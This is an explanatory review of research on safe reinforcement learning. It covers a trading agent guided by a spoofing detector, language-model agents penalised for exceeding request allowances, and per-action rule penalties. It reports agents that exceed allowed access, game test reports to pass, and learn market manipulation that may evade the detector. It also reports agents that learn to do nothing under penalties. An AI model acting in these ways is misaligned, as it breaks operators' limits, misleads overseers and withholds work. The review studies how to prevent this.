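The version used in the experiments estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between a group of neural networks. It also learns the cost function from data. The proof therefore does not fully cover this version, and the evidence for its safety comes from the experiments.

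The researchers first trained safe policies in five simulated tasks with altered physics, and then continued training with the correct physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also has a backup policy, and with two methods that offer no guarantee during training. One of these, primal-dual optimisation, adjusts a penalty weight as the Lagrangian method does. All the methods started from the same safe policies.

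SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks throughout training. Its final return was similar to or higher than that of any competitor that also met the limit. It also outperformed the others on Safety Gym's Point task, where the safe policy came from two million recorded steps. Costs were generally averaged over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

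In another experiment, a real remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The safe policy came from a simulator, and the agent then trained on the car itself. Over five repetitions, the agent's average reward rose to about twice that of the safe policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit.

### How prior knowledge can speed up learning

Restricting an agent usually reduces the return it can reach, but can also help it learn faster. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that uses prior knowledge to estimate the risk of an action before trying it. The method assumes that the agent can see which nearby states are unsafe, as a robot with sensors might, but the agent still has to learn where its actions lead.

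For each action in each state, the agent counts how often each possible next state has followed. The designers can express prior knowledge through the initial counts. Suppose a robot moves along a ledge, and the designers start its counts at nine successful steps and one fall. The estimated risk of falling is 10% before the robot has moved. After ten real steps without a fall, the estimate drops to 1/20, or 5%.

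The agent also considers how much evidence supports its risk estimate. Mitta and colleagues approximate the variance of the risk and calculate an upper limit using Cantelli's inequality, which limits how likely a quantity is to exceed its mean by a given amount. With one fall in ten steps, the estimated risk is 10% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 49%. With ten falls in 100 steps, the estimate is the same, but the upper limit is about 23%. For longer plans, the agent calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps, assuming it chooses the safest known actions after the first. It avoids actions whose risk is too high and otherwise explores as usual.

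Without useful initial counts, a cautious agent may treat a harmless step as a serious risk and refuse to try it. With good counts, it can take that step at once and avoid spending time on dangerous alternatives. If the counts are too optimistic, the agent commits violations before it corrects the counts, and if they are too pessimistic, it may avoid the steps that would provide better evidence.

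*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) shows that limits that apply at every step can also make the rewards easier to learn. Suppose an unsafe shortcut earns either 0 or 20 at random, while the safe road always earns 8. An unrestricted agent needs many trials to estimate the shortcut's average reward, but an agent that already knows the shortcut is forbidden doesn't need to estimate it.

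Zuo and colleagues propose an algorithm whose regret grows much more slowly than √T if each safe policy earns the same total reward every time it runs. But the algorithm starts without a known safe policy, so it commits violations while it learns which actions are unsafe. They prove that some of the regret from this search is unavoidable without prior knowledge of the unsafe actions.

### Learning from human feedback

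An algorithm that trains a language model from human feedback doesn't directly observe how harmful a response is. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that starts from a policy that meets every harmlessness requirement with some margin. Evaluators judge whether responses meet each requirement and compare pairs of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithm uses these judgments to estimate the remaining margins cautiously. It then maximises helpfulness plus a logarithmic term that falls steeply as a margin approaches zero, and it keeps each update small enough to stay within the limits. With high probability, every policy it runs meets the requirements, including the slightly altered copies it uses to find out which changes would help. In experiments on an artificial problem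 and a language model, the margins stayed positive throughout training. A primal-dual method came closer to the best possible reward but repeatedly broke the limits. The guarantee covers a policy's average harmlessness, so individual responses can still be harmful. It also assumes a known mathematical relationship between how harmless a response is and how likely evaluators are to approve it. If evaluators consistently overlook one kind of harm, the algorithm will overestimate the margin, and the policy can break the limit without the data showing it.

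## A trading agent guided by a detector of market manipulation

In Chen and colleagues' method, human evaluators judge whether each response is harmful. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) instead uses a neural network to detect violations by an agent that trades shares in a simulated market. The violation is a form of manipulation called spoofing. The network scores the agent's recent orders, and the score determines how much of the agent's profit counts as reward.

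The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and swaps in the United States, defines spoofing in its guidance as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" (CFTC, 2013). Cancelling an order in good faith is legal, and recklessness is not enough for a violation. Byrd notes that a program that discovers the behaviour while maximising profit may therefore not break the law, but he argues that developers should prevent it anyway.

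### The simulated market and the detector

Byrd used an open-source simulation with just over 1,000 trading programs. Half trade at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and nearly all the others trade when the price differs from their estimate. The remaining ten predict short-term price changes from the order book, the list of unfilled orders. In Byrd's first experiment, spoofing harmed these ten programs.

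To obtain labelled examples, he wrote a program that spoofs, simulated 1,160 market days, and cut each trader's record into sequences of 20 actions. Of the 2,611,707 sequences, 84,666 (about 3.2%) came from the program while it was spoofing. He trained a network to give each sequence a score Θ between 0 and 1, where 1 means spoofing. He held back 20% of the data for testing. On that data, the network missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 others, a detection rate of about 99.99% and a false-positive rate of about 0.007%.

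These rates describe how well the detector recognises one hand-written program. Byrd shuffled the sequences before splitting them, so the test data came from the same simulated days as the training data. The detector also uses only whether each action is an order or a cancellation and whether it concerns buying or selling. It has no direct information about intent, which is central to the CFTC's definition. It did generalise to a second hand-written spoofing policy, which it gave an average score of 0.842, compared with 0.000 for an honest policy.

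### Scaling down the profit

Byrd's agent learns by Q-learning. Its reward is the profit or loss when it sells its shares, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange. The first intervention, reward shaping, changes the reward r for a profitable sale to

r′ = r × (1 − Θ).

Suppose a violation earns 100 and honest trading earns 60. With shaping, a detector score Θ of 0.3 reduces the violation's reward to 70, so violating still pays more. Honest trading pays more only when 100(1 − Θ) is less than 60, which requires Θ to exceed 0.4. In general, Θ must exceed the violation gain G divided by the violation's original reward. If the detector also gives honest sales a score of 0.05, they earn 57 and the threshold rises to 0.43.

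The formula has no penalty weight λ that a designer could raise to compensate for a weak detector. If Θ is only 0.2, shaping leaves the violation with a reward of 80. Subtracting λΘ instead would deter the violation once λ exceeded 200. The usual legal remedy, a fine, is also subtracted from the gains. *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets* (Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, 2020) models an investor who weighs the gains from spoofing against an expected fine and spoofs less as the fine increases. In a talk on the model, Cartea (2020) added that if the expected fine is large enough, it is best not to spoof at all.

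Even the maximum score of 1 only reduces the profit from a violation to zero, so apart from the fees, shaping never makes a violation worse than doing nothing. An agent that hasn't yet learned to profit from honest trading therefore still gains from any violation that scores below 1. But a false alarm can't turn an honest profit into a loss, so shaping is less likely than a large fixed penalty to make the agent stop trading.

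In an earlier paper, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) trained agents in text games with a classifier that scores actions as socially acceptable or unacceptable. In one version, they multiplied the game's reward by the "acceptable" score minus the "unacceptable" score. This can turn a positive reward for an unacceptable action into a penalty, but it would also turn a negative reward for such an action into a positive one.

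### Changing which action the agent picks

The second intervention, action reranking, leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Without it, the agent picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the action's estimated value. With reranking, the detector first scores the sequence that each possible action would produce, and the probability becomes proportional to

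e^[Q(s, a) × (1 − Θ)].

This works as intended only if Q is positive. Multiplying a negative value by a number between 0 and 1 raises it toward zero, which makes the action more probable. The next table shows the effect for two actions with equal value, one with a score of 0.9 and the other with a score of 0.

| Estimated value of both actions | Chance of the flagged action without reranking | Chance with reranking |
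|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 50% | 86% |

Byrd does not discuss negative values, which seem likely to occur because sales at a loss and exchange fees both produce negative rewards. He rescaled the rewards before training, which would avoid the problem if every reward stayed above zero, but the paper does not give the scale. It would be safer to multiply the probability itself by (1 − Θ) and then adjust the probabilities to add up to one. The flagged action's probability would then fall to 9% in all three rows.

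Byrd took reranking from Al Nahian and colleagues, who also multiply an action's score by the classifier's output. Their action scores can be negative too, so their formula has the same weakness.

Reranking does not reduce the profit the agent records for a violation. If the agent has learned that spoofing is profitable, only the detector keeps it from acting on that estimate, much as the Atari agents relied on the Blocker. Shaping changes the estimates, so its effect could last longer if a developer removed the detector. Byrd did not test either agent without the detector.

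### Profit and detected spoofing

Byrd trained each learning agent for ten market days and tested it over ten more, with ten repetitions. He compared the guided agents with two hand-written policies and two unguided learners. One unguided learner, the restricted agent, could only buy at the available price, sell or do nothing. The other unguided learner and both guided agents could also place and cancel limit orders, which execute only at a set price or better.

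| Agent | Average Θ | Daily profit ($) | Average order-book trader's daily profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Spoofing policy | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Unguided agent, all actions | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Guided by action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

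Nobody programmed the unguided agent to spoof or rewarded it specifically for spoofing, yet its detector score was almost as high as the spoofing policy's, and it earned more. Shaping reduced the average score by 90% and reranking by 94%. The guided agents kept about a third of the unguided agent's profit and avoided its rare but very large losses. Byrd concludes that they made a high profit without learning to spoof.

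The profit comparison depends on the size of the limit orders. The $61,764 comes from orders of 2,500 shares. With 1,500 shares, the unguided agent earned $120,997, and the guided agents' profits are 17% to 18% of that.

Removing actions prevented violations better than guidance did. The restricted agent can't spoof, regardless of the detector's accuracy, because it never has an unfilled order to cancel. But it earned only about 2% as much as the guided agents. To explain that gap, we need to know whether the guided agents were making legitimate trades that the restriction blocks or profiting from manipulation that the detector missed.

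### Evidence that does not depend on the detector

Byrd states that he equates spoofing with a high detector score. The study has no separate count of spoofing by the learning agents, so the fall in Θ shows only that detected violations fell. The agents may have shifted to manipulation that the detector does not recognise. The detector's accuracy on the original program can't rule this out, because training pushed the guided agents to produce different sequences.

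The other traders' results are the only evidence of harm that does not depend on the detector, and they are mixed. The average order-book trader lost about 89% less with a guided agent in the market than with the unguided agent. But it still lost more than 47 times as much as with the restricted agent, and over half as much as with the hand-written spoofing policy. The order-book trader closest to the exchange made $2,123 a day alongside the restricted agent. It lost $10,882 or $12,070 a day alongside a guided agent, depending on which one, and $14,827 alongside the spoofing policy.

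These losses do not prove that the guided agents spoofed. Large limit orders can influence traders who read the order book even if the agent wants them filled. Byrd did not include an agent that could place limit orders but never cancel them. Such an agent couldn't spoof under the CFTC's definition, so if it also earned about $20,000 a day, the guided agents' profit could plausibly have come from honest trading.

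The shaping formula gives another reason for doubt. Using the daily averages as a rough guide, a score of 0.755 would reduce the unguided agent's profit of $61,764 to about $15,100. This is still 29 times what the honest policy earned, and Θ would have to exceed 0.99 to make the honest policy the better choice. The actual scores at the moment of a profitable sale may have been higher than the average. The shaped agent's own behaviour would keep about $18,500 after the reduction. On these figures, the agent had little reason to imitate the honest policy and more reason to find behaviour that was profitable and low-scoring, whether or not it was honest.

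*The Agentic Regulator*, a 2025 paper on governing AI in finance, describes an earlier simulation in which a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to disguise it as market making, the legitimate business of offering both to buy and to sell. The paper presents detection as one part of a wider regulatory system. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, and he recommends using several detectors together. Keeping one of them out of training would also give a more independent measure, although all the detectors might miss the same behaviour. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a language model against a monitor.

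Al Nahian and colleagues did separate the two roles. They labelled the actions in each game themselves and hid the labels from the agents. In one game, a superhero can stop a bank robbery quickly by force or more slowly by persuasion. An agent trained only on the game's reward learned to prefer force. The agents whose rewards depended on the classifier almost always chose the acceptable route. The reranked agent did so less consistently, because the classifier misjudged some descriptions of acceptable actions. Evaluating the agents with the classifier's own scores would have repeated those errors and hidden them.

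### Later work on learned manipulation

Other researchers have since found that agents can learn to manipulate markets when rewarded only for profit. Warlick (2024), in *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders*, a student project that Byrd supervised, replaced the original agent's table of values with a neural network. The new agent also learned to spoof when it could place and cancel limit orders, although it often found profitable strategies without spoofing. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a different kind of manipulation with a different algorithm. Their agent found profitable manipulative strategies at intermediate price volatility without being given a model of the market. At high volatility, both this agent and a conventional method that estimated the market's parameters failed.

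How much an agent gains from manipulation depends on the market. In the simulations in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), spoofing earned much less in highly liquid markets, where traders can buy and sell easily. A smaller gain lowers the score that shaping needs. If the violation in the earlier example earned 70 instead of 100, the threshold for Θ would fall from 0.4 to about 0.14. In *Spoofing and Manipulating*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) derive conditions under which any learning algorithm will learn to manipulate the order book, and report that conditions on the Nasdaq exchange favour such manipulation.

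None of these studies retests shaping or reranking. Byrd's newer simulator, described in *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (2025), would allow a more realistic test because it runs on records of real orders.

Future detectors may also need to cover more than one trader's orders. Warlick's detector, based on a newer type of network, reached 99.9% accuracy, but he points out that several cooperating agents could spread a manipulative sequence over different connections to the exchange. A detector would then have to examine combinations of connections. Counting single connections, there are 1,023 combinations for ten connections and more than a million for 20. Manipulation can also occur without orders. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) studies a trading agent that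 also controls a language model and uses it to post messages that other traders read. The 2022 detector, which takes only orders and cancellations as input, would not score those messages.

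## Language-model agents with resource allowances, where every violation is recorded

Byrd could measure the learning agents' spoofing only with the detector that guided them. Shen avoids this problem by using rules that a program can check exactly, such as a maximum number of requests to an outside service. The environment keeps the running total, so it flags every violation and never flags a compliant attempt (d = 1 and f = 0). A fall in detected violations therefore means that the agents committed fewer violations.

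### Tasks in which breaking the rule pays

In the API task, a language-model agent must finish a set of computing jobs before a deadline. It can run a job locally or send it to an external service, which uses up requests. The instructions state how many requests the agent may make, but nothing stops it from making more. If it has made u requests and the next job needs q, sending that job breaks the rule when u + q exceeds the allowance. Switching to another account doesn't reset the count. The reward measures the value of the jobs completed, so any reward the agent gains by exceeding its allowance comes from real work.

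Shen builds tasks in which the agent can reach the basic goal without breaking the rule, but some violation earns more than any compliant strategy. A program checks that the goal is reachable by running a compliant solution through the same tools the agent uses. Checking that a violation earns more requires knowing the most a compliant strategy could earn, or at least an upper bound on it. In a task about releasing invoices, for example, no compliant strategy can earn more than 0.87, and a violating run earned 0.91.

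The same bound separates profitable violations, where the agent earns more than any compliant strategy could, from unprofitable ones, where the agent exceeds its allowance but earns no more than the bound.

The tasks follow a method from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (Shen, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from a mathematical problem with a known solution, and a language model then turns the problem into tools and documents. Most generators of such environments write the environment first and work out the scoring afterwards. Shen adds a rule to the problem, but the agent can still use the tools to break it. Rules at a real workplace are often vaguer, and somebody has to notice any violation.

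### A penalty larger than the gain

During training, the agent's reward is

R − λI,

where R is the task reward and I is 1 if the attempt contains any violation and 0 otherwise. With perfect detection, λ only has to exceed the violation gain G, and Shen sets it to 1.

That is far more than the known examples require. In the invoice task, the violating run earned 0.04 more than the best compliant strategy. In another task, a violating run earned 1.000, while a compliant run could earn at most 0.947. On one API task, a compliant run with nine requests completed 0.708 of the possible work, so if reward equals completed work, G is at most 0.292. The original method scales reward from 0 to 1, so G can't exceed 1 in any task. A violating attempt then ends with a reward of zero or less, however much work it does.

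Shen reports results only for λ = 1, so we don't know whether a penalty just above G would train the model as well. The penalty is also the same for one excess request as for twenty, so an agent that has already gone over the limit incurs no further penalty by continuing.

### Violations and work on the API task

Shen started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one copy with GRPO on the task reward alone and another on the reward with the penalty. The test used 24 API tasks, each with a restricted allowance and with a larger, authorised one. Two attempts at each task gave 48 attempts per condition.

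| | Base model | Task-trained | Penalty-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Real work, restricted | .675 | .908 | .689 |
| Real work, authorised | .834 | .999 | .965 |
| Attempts with all work done, authorised | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

Training on the task reward nearly tripled the violation rate, although the instructions stated the allowance every time. Of the task-trained model's 36 violations, 34 were profitable, compared with fewer than half of the base model's. The penalty-trained model broke the rule in four attempts. None of these violations was profitable, so they look more like mistakes than a strategy.

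Under the restricted allowance, the penalty-trained model did 24% less work than the task-trained model. Part of that difference is work the task-trained model had no permission to do, which the penalty is meant to prevent. The authorised allowance is a fairer test of lost performance because both models may use the extra requests. Under that allowance, the penalty-trained model did 3.4% less work than the task-trained model and 16% more than the base model.

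A model could avoid the penalty by making few external requests regardless of its allowance. Shen checked for this on 24 new API tasks with four allowances, each worded two ways. The next table averages results across the two wordings, so each cell covers 96 attempts.

| Allowance | Work: base | Work: task-trained | Work: penalty-trained | Profitable violations: task-trained | Profitable violations: penalty-trained |
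|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | .31 | .38 | .31 | 12 | 0 |
| Restricted | .63 | .89 | .68 | 68 | 0 |
| Intermediate | .71 | .94 | .87 | 55 | 1 |
| Expanded | .75 | .99 | .98 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty-trained model had learned to use the allowance it was given. It did more work each time the allowance rose, and with the expanded allowance it did almost as much as the task-trained model.

The penalty preserved less performance in the Validation task, in which the agent repairs software and publishes a test report. The agent can publish an outdated report that shows a pass, so the reward no longer measures the repair. A model trained on that reward broke the rule in all 48 restricted attempts. Even with broader permission, its actual repair score was .208, against .926 for the base model. With the penalty, the violations disappeared and the repair score was .813, still below the base model's.

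These results come from a preprint and a single small model, trained once for each role in a comparison, so a second training run might give different rates. The number of attempts is also small. Even if all the attempts were independent, four violations in 48 would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 20%. Shen suggests that stronger models may start out safer but could also learn subtler violations, and has not tested either idea.

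All the counts describe models after training, but the model also breaks the rule during training. At the base model's rate, the first hundred restricted attempts would contain about 27 violations.

### When only some tasks reward a violation

Real training data would probably contain a mix of tasks, many of which offer no profitable violation. Shen imitated this by giving the agent the larger allowance, which permits the same requests, in some training tasks. The tasks with a restricted allowance are conflict tasks, because the reward favours breaking the rule. None of the models in this comparison received a penalty.

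After training on the same 64 tasks, a model that had met a conflict in 25% of its attempts committed profitable violations in 18.8% of restricted API tests, compared with 81.3% for a model that had met a conflict in every attempt. The two performed almost equally well on authorised work (.999 and .983), so the model didn't need the conflict tasks to learn that work.

However, with longer training on the 25% mixture, profitable violations reached 97.9% after 128 updates. That run covered 256 tasks, about 64 of which would have been conflict tasks.

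| Conflict share | Training tasks | Approximate number of conflict tasks | Profitable violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64 | 16 | 18.8% |
| 100% | 64 | 64 | 81.3% |
| 25% | 256 | 64 | 97.9% |

On these figures, the ordinary tasks delayed the violations but did not prevent them, as the incentives would lead us to expect. The agent can tell from its instructions which allowance applies, so it can behave differently in the two kinds of task. Adding ordinary tasks does not change G in the conflict tasks, where the most rewarding policy is still to break the rule.

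Results were less regular for Allocation, a task about spreading a limited resource over several periods. The final rate of profitable violations was 83.3% when conflict tasks made up 25% of the mixture, 50% when they made up about half, and 68.8% when they were the only tasks. The runs differed in length, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the share of conflict tasks.

### Adding the penalty late

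Shen also tested whether a penalty could correct a model that had already learned to exceed its allowance. Two copies of a task-trained model continued training, one with the penalty and one without. On the API task, the unpenalised copy broke the rule in 44 of 48 attempts and the penalised copy in 34. On Allocation, the numbers were 43 and 31. Performance on authorised API work hardly differed, at 1.000 and .995, and the penalised copy did better on Allocation, with .767 against .661.

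Adding the penalty late therefore only partly repaired the model's behavior. Its API violation rate was still 71%, compared with 8.3% for the model trained with the penalty from the start. The two experiments used different sets of test tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison of timing, but the gap is large.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, point out a property of group-based methods such as GRPO that may explain part of it. If all eight attempts in a group exceed the allowance, the penalty lowers each attempt's reward by 1 and the group average by 1. Each reward then differs from the average by the same amount as it would without a penalty, so training still favours the attempt that did the most work.

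If each attempt breaks the rule with a probability of 44/48, independently of the others, all eight attempts break it in about half of the groups. At the base model's rate of 27.1%, this happens in about three groups in 100,000. Both figures would be higher in practice, because the model breaks the rule more often on some tasks than on others. A late penalty can still work through the remaining groups, where even one compliant attempt stands out sharply, but there are fewer such groups the more firmly the model has learned the violation. The language models in the Absent Supervisor maze had a similar problem when the safe route never appeared in a group.

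*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) tests timing more directly, though for a different kind of shortcut. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about videos and measured the share of its answers that stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. A high share suggests that the model is answering without following the video. Without a penalty, the share rose from under 0.8 to about 0.91, mostly between training steps 16 and 24.

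Xu then added a penalty with λ = 1 at three points in training and trained for 50 more steps each time. The share fell to 0.60 when Xu added the penalty before the rise, and to between 0.74 and 0.78 when Xu added it during the rise. The share stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when Xu added it afterwards.

Xu concludes that there is a critical period for intervention, but another run in the paper makes this less certain. With the same penalty applied from the first step, the share still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67 over 150 steps. A late penalty might therefore have worked if it had been applied for more than 50 steps. The run also shows that an early penalty doesn't always stop the shortcut from forming. Xu ran each penalised condition only once.

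Developers can also intervene before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. When the researchers removed every example of hacking from the material the model imitated before reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later training. A flat penalty on detected hacking during reinforcement learning kept the rate below 20%. Both methods preserved legitimate performance but depended on knowing which attempts were hacks.

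### Stopping the agent at its limit

An environment that counts every request could refuse the first one above the allowance. Shen lets the model exceed the allowance in order to study what it learns. Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches in a separate experiment with limits on an agent's requests, steps or generated text. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. The agent saw its total and remaining budget at every turn.

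The table covers four of their ten reward designs. They counted a task as a success only if the agent finished it within the limit. The last column gives each design's average distance, in percentage points, from the best design at each limit.

| Treatment of an attempt that reaches the limit | Shortfall in success |
|---|---|
| Stop it and score the work done so far | 7.56 |
| Let it continue, but give no reward if it goes over | 3.33 |
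| Let it continue, and give −1 if it goes over | 6.00 |
| Let it continue, and subtract a penalty that adjusts during training | 7.46 |

Lamb and colleagues suggest that stopping the attempt removes useful training data, because the model never learns from what it would have done past the limit. Full compliance during training is also not evidence that such a model would stop by itself. The fixed reward of −1 generally produced the best compliance without a cutoff, but may have made the model hesitant near the limit.

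The reward in the last row has the same form as Shen's, with a penalty subtracted from the task reward when an attempt exceeds its allowance. When every attempt in a group exceeds the allowance, training can still reinforce the ones that complete the task. Withholding the reward avoids this, because every attempt in such a group scores zero. This may be why withholding did better, but another possible reason is that the adjustable penalty started at zero and took time to grow, as in the Safety Gym experiments.

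Continuing past the limit does little harm when the excess is a few simulated requests. If a violation could damage something, a designer might accept the lower success rate to prevent violations during training. Lamb and colleagues also recommend a cutoff after training wherever the limit is strict, because no design complied in every setting. Most of their comparisons use one training run per design.

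### Rules the model did not train on

A penalty is more useful if the model also follows rules that nobody penalised it for breaking. Shen tested the models trained on the API and Allocation tasks on a release task, in which the agent processes data, tests the result and gets approval before publishing it. After the test has passed, the owner changes the testing rule, and a later review changes the terms of approval. The result is still correct, but the old report and approval are no longer valid. In one recorded run, the task-trained model published with the old approval, while the penalty-trained model obtained a new report and a new approval first.

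On 32 such tasks, with two attempts at each, the task-trained model finished without a violation in 53.1% of attempts and the penalty-trained model in 89.1%. Both models did all of the work. The base model's rate was 67.2%, so the penalty-trained model improved on it by 22 points. The rest of the 36-point difference arose because training on the task reward alone made violations more common.

The benefit was smaller when the task also involved a permission that the owner withdrew and later restored with new terms. The base model completed 42.2% of attempts safely, the task-trained model 45.3% and the penalty-trained model 56.3%. Results also varied with the setting, even when the underlying release task was the same. The penalty-trained model completed 87.5% of attempts safely when the story was about a warehouse and 45.8% when it was about public services.

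Transfer was even weaker in the other direction. Shen took models trained only on Validation, where the rule concerns test reports, and tested them on new Allocation tasks, where it concerns spending. The task-trained model broke the spending rule in 46 of 62 attempts, while the penalty-trained model and the base model each broke it in 39. The penalty for misusing reports prevented the increase in spending violations seen with task training, but did not reduce them below the base model's level.

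## Command-line and customer-service agents with penalties on single actions

Shen's penalty was the same whether an attempt broke the rule once or twenty times. RLVP, a training method that Li and Shi described in July 2026, penalises each forbidden action separately. Li works at Pine AI, a company whose assistant makes phone calls and handles customer service for its users. Such an assistant shouldn't keep calling someone who doesn't answer, call outside business hours or skip an identity check. An agent can't learn these rules from a reward for the outcome alone, and breaking them often makes the outcome look better, so the violation gain G is positive.

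Li and Shi tested the method on command-line tasks, simulated customer service, software repair and mathematical proofs. They did not test it on live calls, where they say repeated controlled experiments would be impractical. They report that a coding agent planned and ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.

### Separate signals for actions and outcomes

A rule engine, an ordinary program, compares each action with a list of rules and applies the penalty when the action breaks one. In a set of file-handling tasks, for example, the agent loses reward when it overwrites a file it has never read or submits a change it has not tested. It earns a credit when it does what a rule requires. A separate reward at the end depends on the outcome.

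Ordinary GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same score. Li and Shi attach the penalty to the text of the offending action and scale it separately from the outcome reward, so training can discourage that action without discouraging the rest of the attempt. When they added the penalty and the outcome reward into a single total, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the same success rate.

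Like Shen's environment, the engine flags every breach of its rules and nothing else. But Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, and the counts leave out any harmful action that no rule covers.

### What a penalty adds when every attempt fails

GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, and two of them contain one violation each, penalized by 1.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Score from outcome | Penalty | Score from penalty |
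|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Every outcome reward equals the group average, so the outcome gives the model nothing to learn from. The penalties average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which produces the scores in the last column. Training now makes the violations in A and B less likely. A penalty of 0.1 would produce the same scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size.

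Counting single actions also helps when every attempt breaks a rule. If the four attempts contain 4, 2, 1 and 1 violations, a penalty on whole attempts is the same for all four, but a penalty on each violating action is smallest for the last two.

Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome are common. At a success rate of 12%, all attempts would fail in about 60% of groups of four if all tasks were equally hard, and in more if difficulty varied. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 groups of four had identical rewards in a training run on school mathematics. Long tasks make the problem worse. If a task requires six correct actions in a row and the agent picks each with a probability of 30%, only about one in 172 groups of eight contains a success.

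Other methods can also restore a difference between attempts without a penalty. *VeriGate* (2026) scores individual steps with a learned model, but only when the outcome rewards in a group are uninformative. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, instead favour the failed attempts in which a larger share of steps led to new observations. When they resumed failed attempts from the point where each had ended, those with more new observations were only slightly more likely to succeed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Restoring a difference therefore gives the model something to learn, but what it learns may not bring it closer to completing the task.

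Li and Shi found the same in software repair. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that could solve almost none of the bugs. With the outcome reward alone, it made about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. With penalties and credits, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. The penalised behaviours also became rarer, but the model still fixed no bugs.

### The inaction trap

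If penalties are the only signal, an agent's best possible total reward is zero, and it can guarantee that by doing nothing. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They trained Qwen3-30B to write formal proofs with a penalty for every step that the proof checker rejected and no reward for finishing. Success fell to essentially zero on all three random seeds. When they added a credit for desired actions, success recovered to 100% in one run, but the other two still collapsed. All runs with three other signals, each without a penalty, kept working.

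An outcome reward may not stop an agent from learning to do nothing. Suppose an agent receives 1 for success and loses λ for each violation. If it succeeds in 12.2% of episodes and commits 3.71 violations per episode, it gains from trying only when λ is below 0.122 / 3.71, or about 0.033. At λ = 0.1, its average total is −0.249, while doing nothing scores 0. Trying without committing violations would score higher still, but the agent has to discover how to do that before it gives up.

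In a simulation of an airline's customer service, Li and Shi applied general rules about the order of actions, such as confirming before certain operations. The agent could most reliably obey these rules by never carrying out those operations, and within a few rounds of training it had stopped doing its job.

### Four design rules and the evidence for them

Li and Shi recommend the following:

1. Penalise only what a program can verify and what the outcome reward does not already measure.
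2. Keep the outcome reward, so that the agent still has a reason to do the task.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative.
4. Make sure the agent can reach the compliant behaviour, and define the target as a concrete action that the agent can't fake.

Their ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, support the third rule. Without the credit, the agent learned to comply more slowly and less reliably. In the file-handling tasks, it also finished with a lower success rate.

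The fourth rule matters most when the agent never takes the right action by chance. In one task, the agent had to read an access-control file and request access before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when its instructions included the rule. Every method based on reward alone ended with a success rate of zero, because a credit can't reinforce an action that the agent never takes. With one added demonstration generated from the rule, the agent succeeded on every new example.

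The evidence on reducing penalties and credits over time is mixed. In the file-handling tasks, phasing them out preserved final success, because agents whose penalties and credits stayed constant drifted towards long episodes full of unnecessary compliance. In theorem proving, a credit for progress worked about as well when it stayed constant. The agent reached 90% success after 4.4 rounds with the constant credit and after 5.3 when the credit was phased out.

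Li and Shi also replaced the rule engine with the model's own judgement, to test what happens when the target is not verifiable. In a consumer-service task, a 1.7-billion-parameter model flagged every violation, and 94% of its flags were correct. But agents trained on the resulting penalties averaged 0.94 violations per episode and never succeeded. Agents trained with the rule engine averaged 0.38 violations per episode and had a success rate of 33%.

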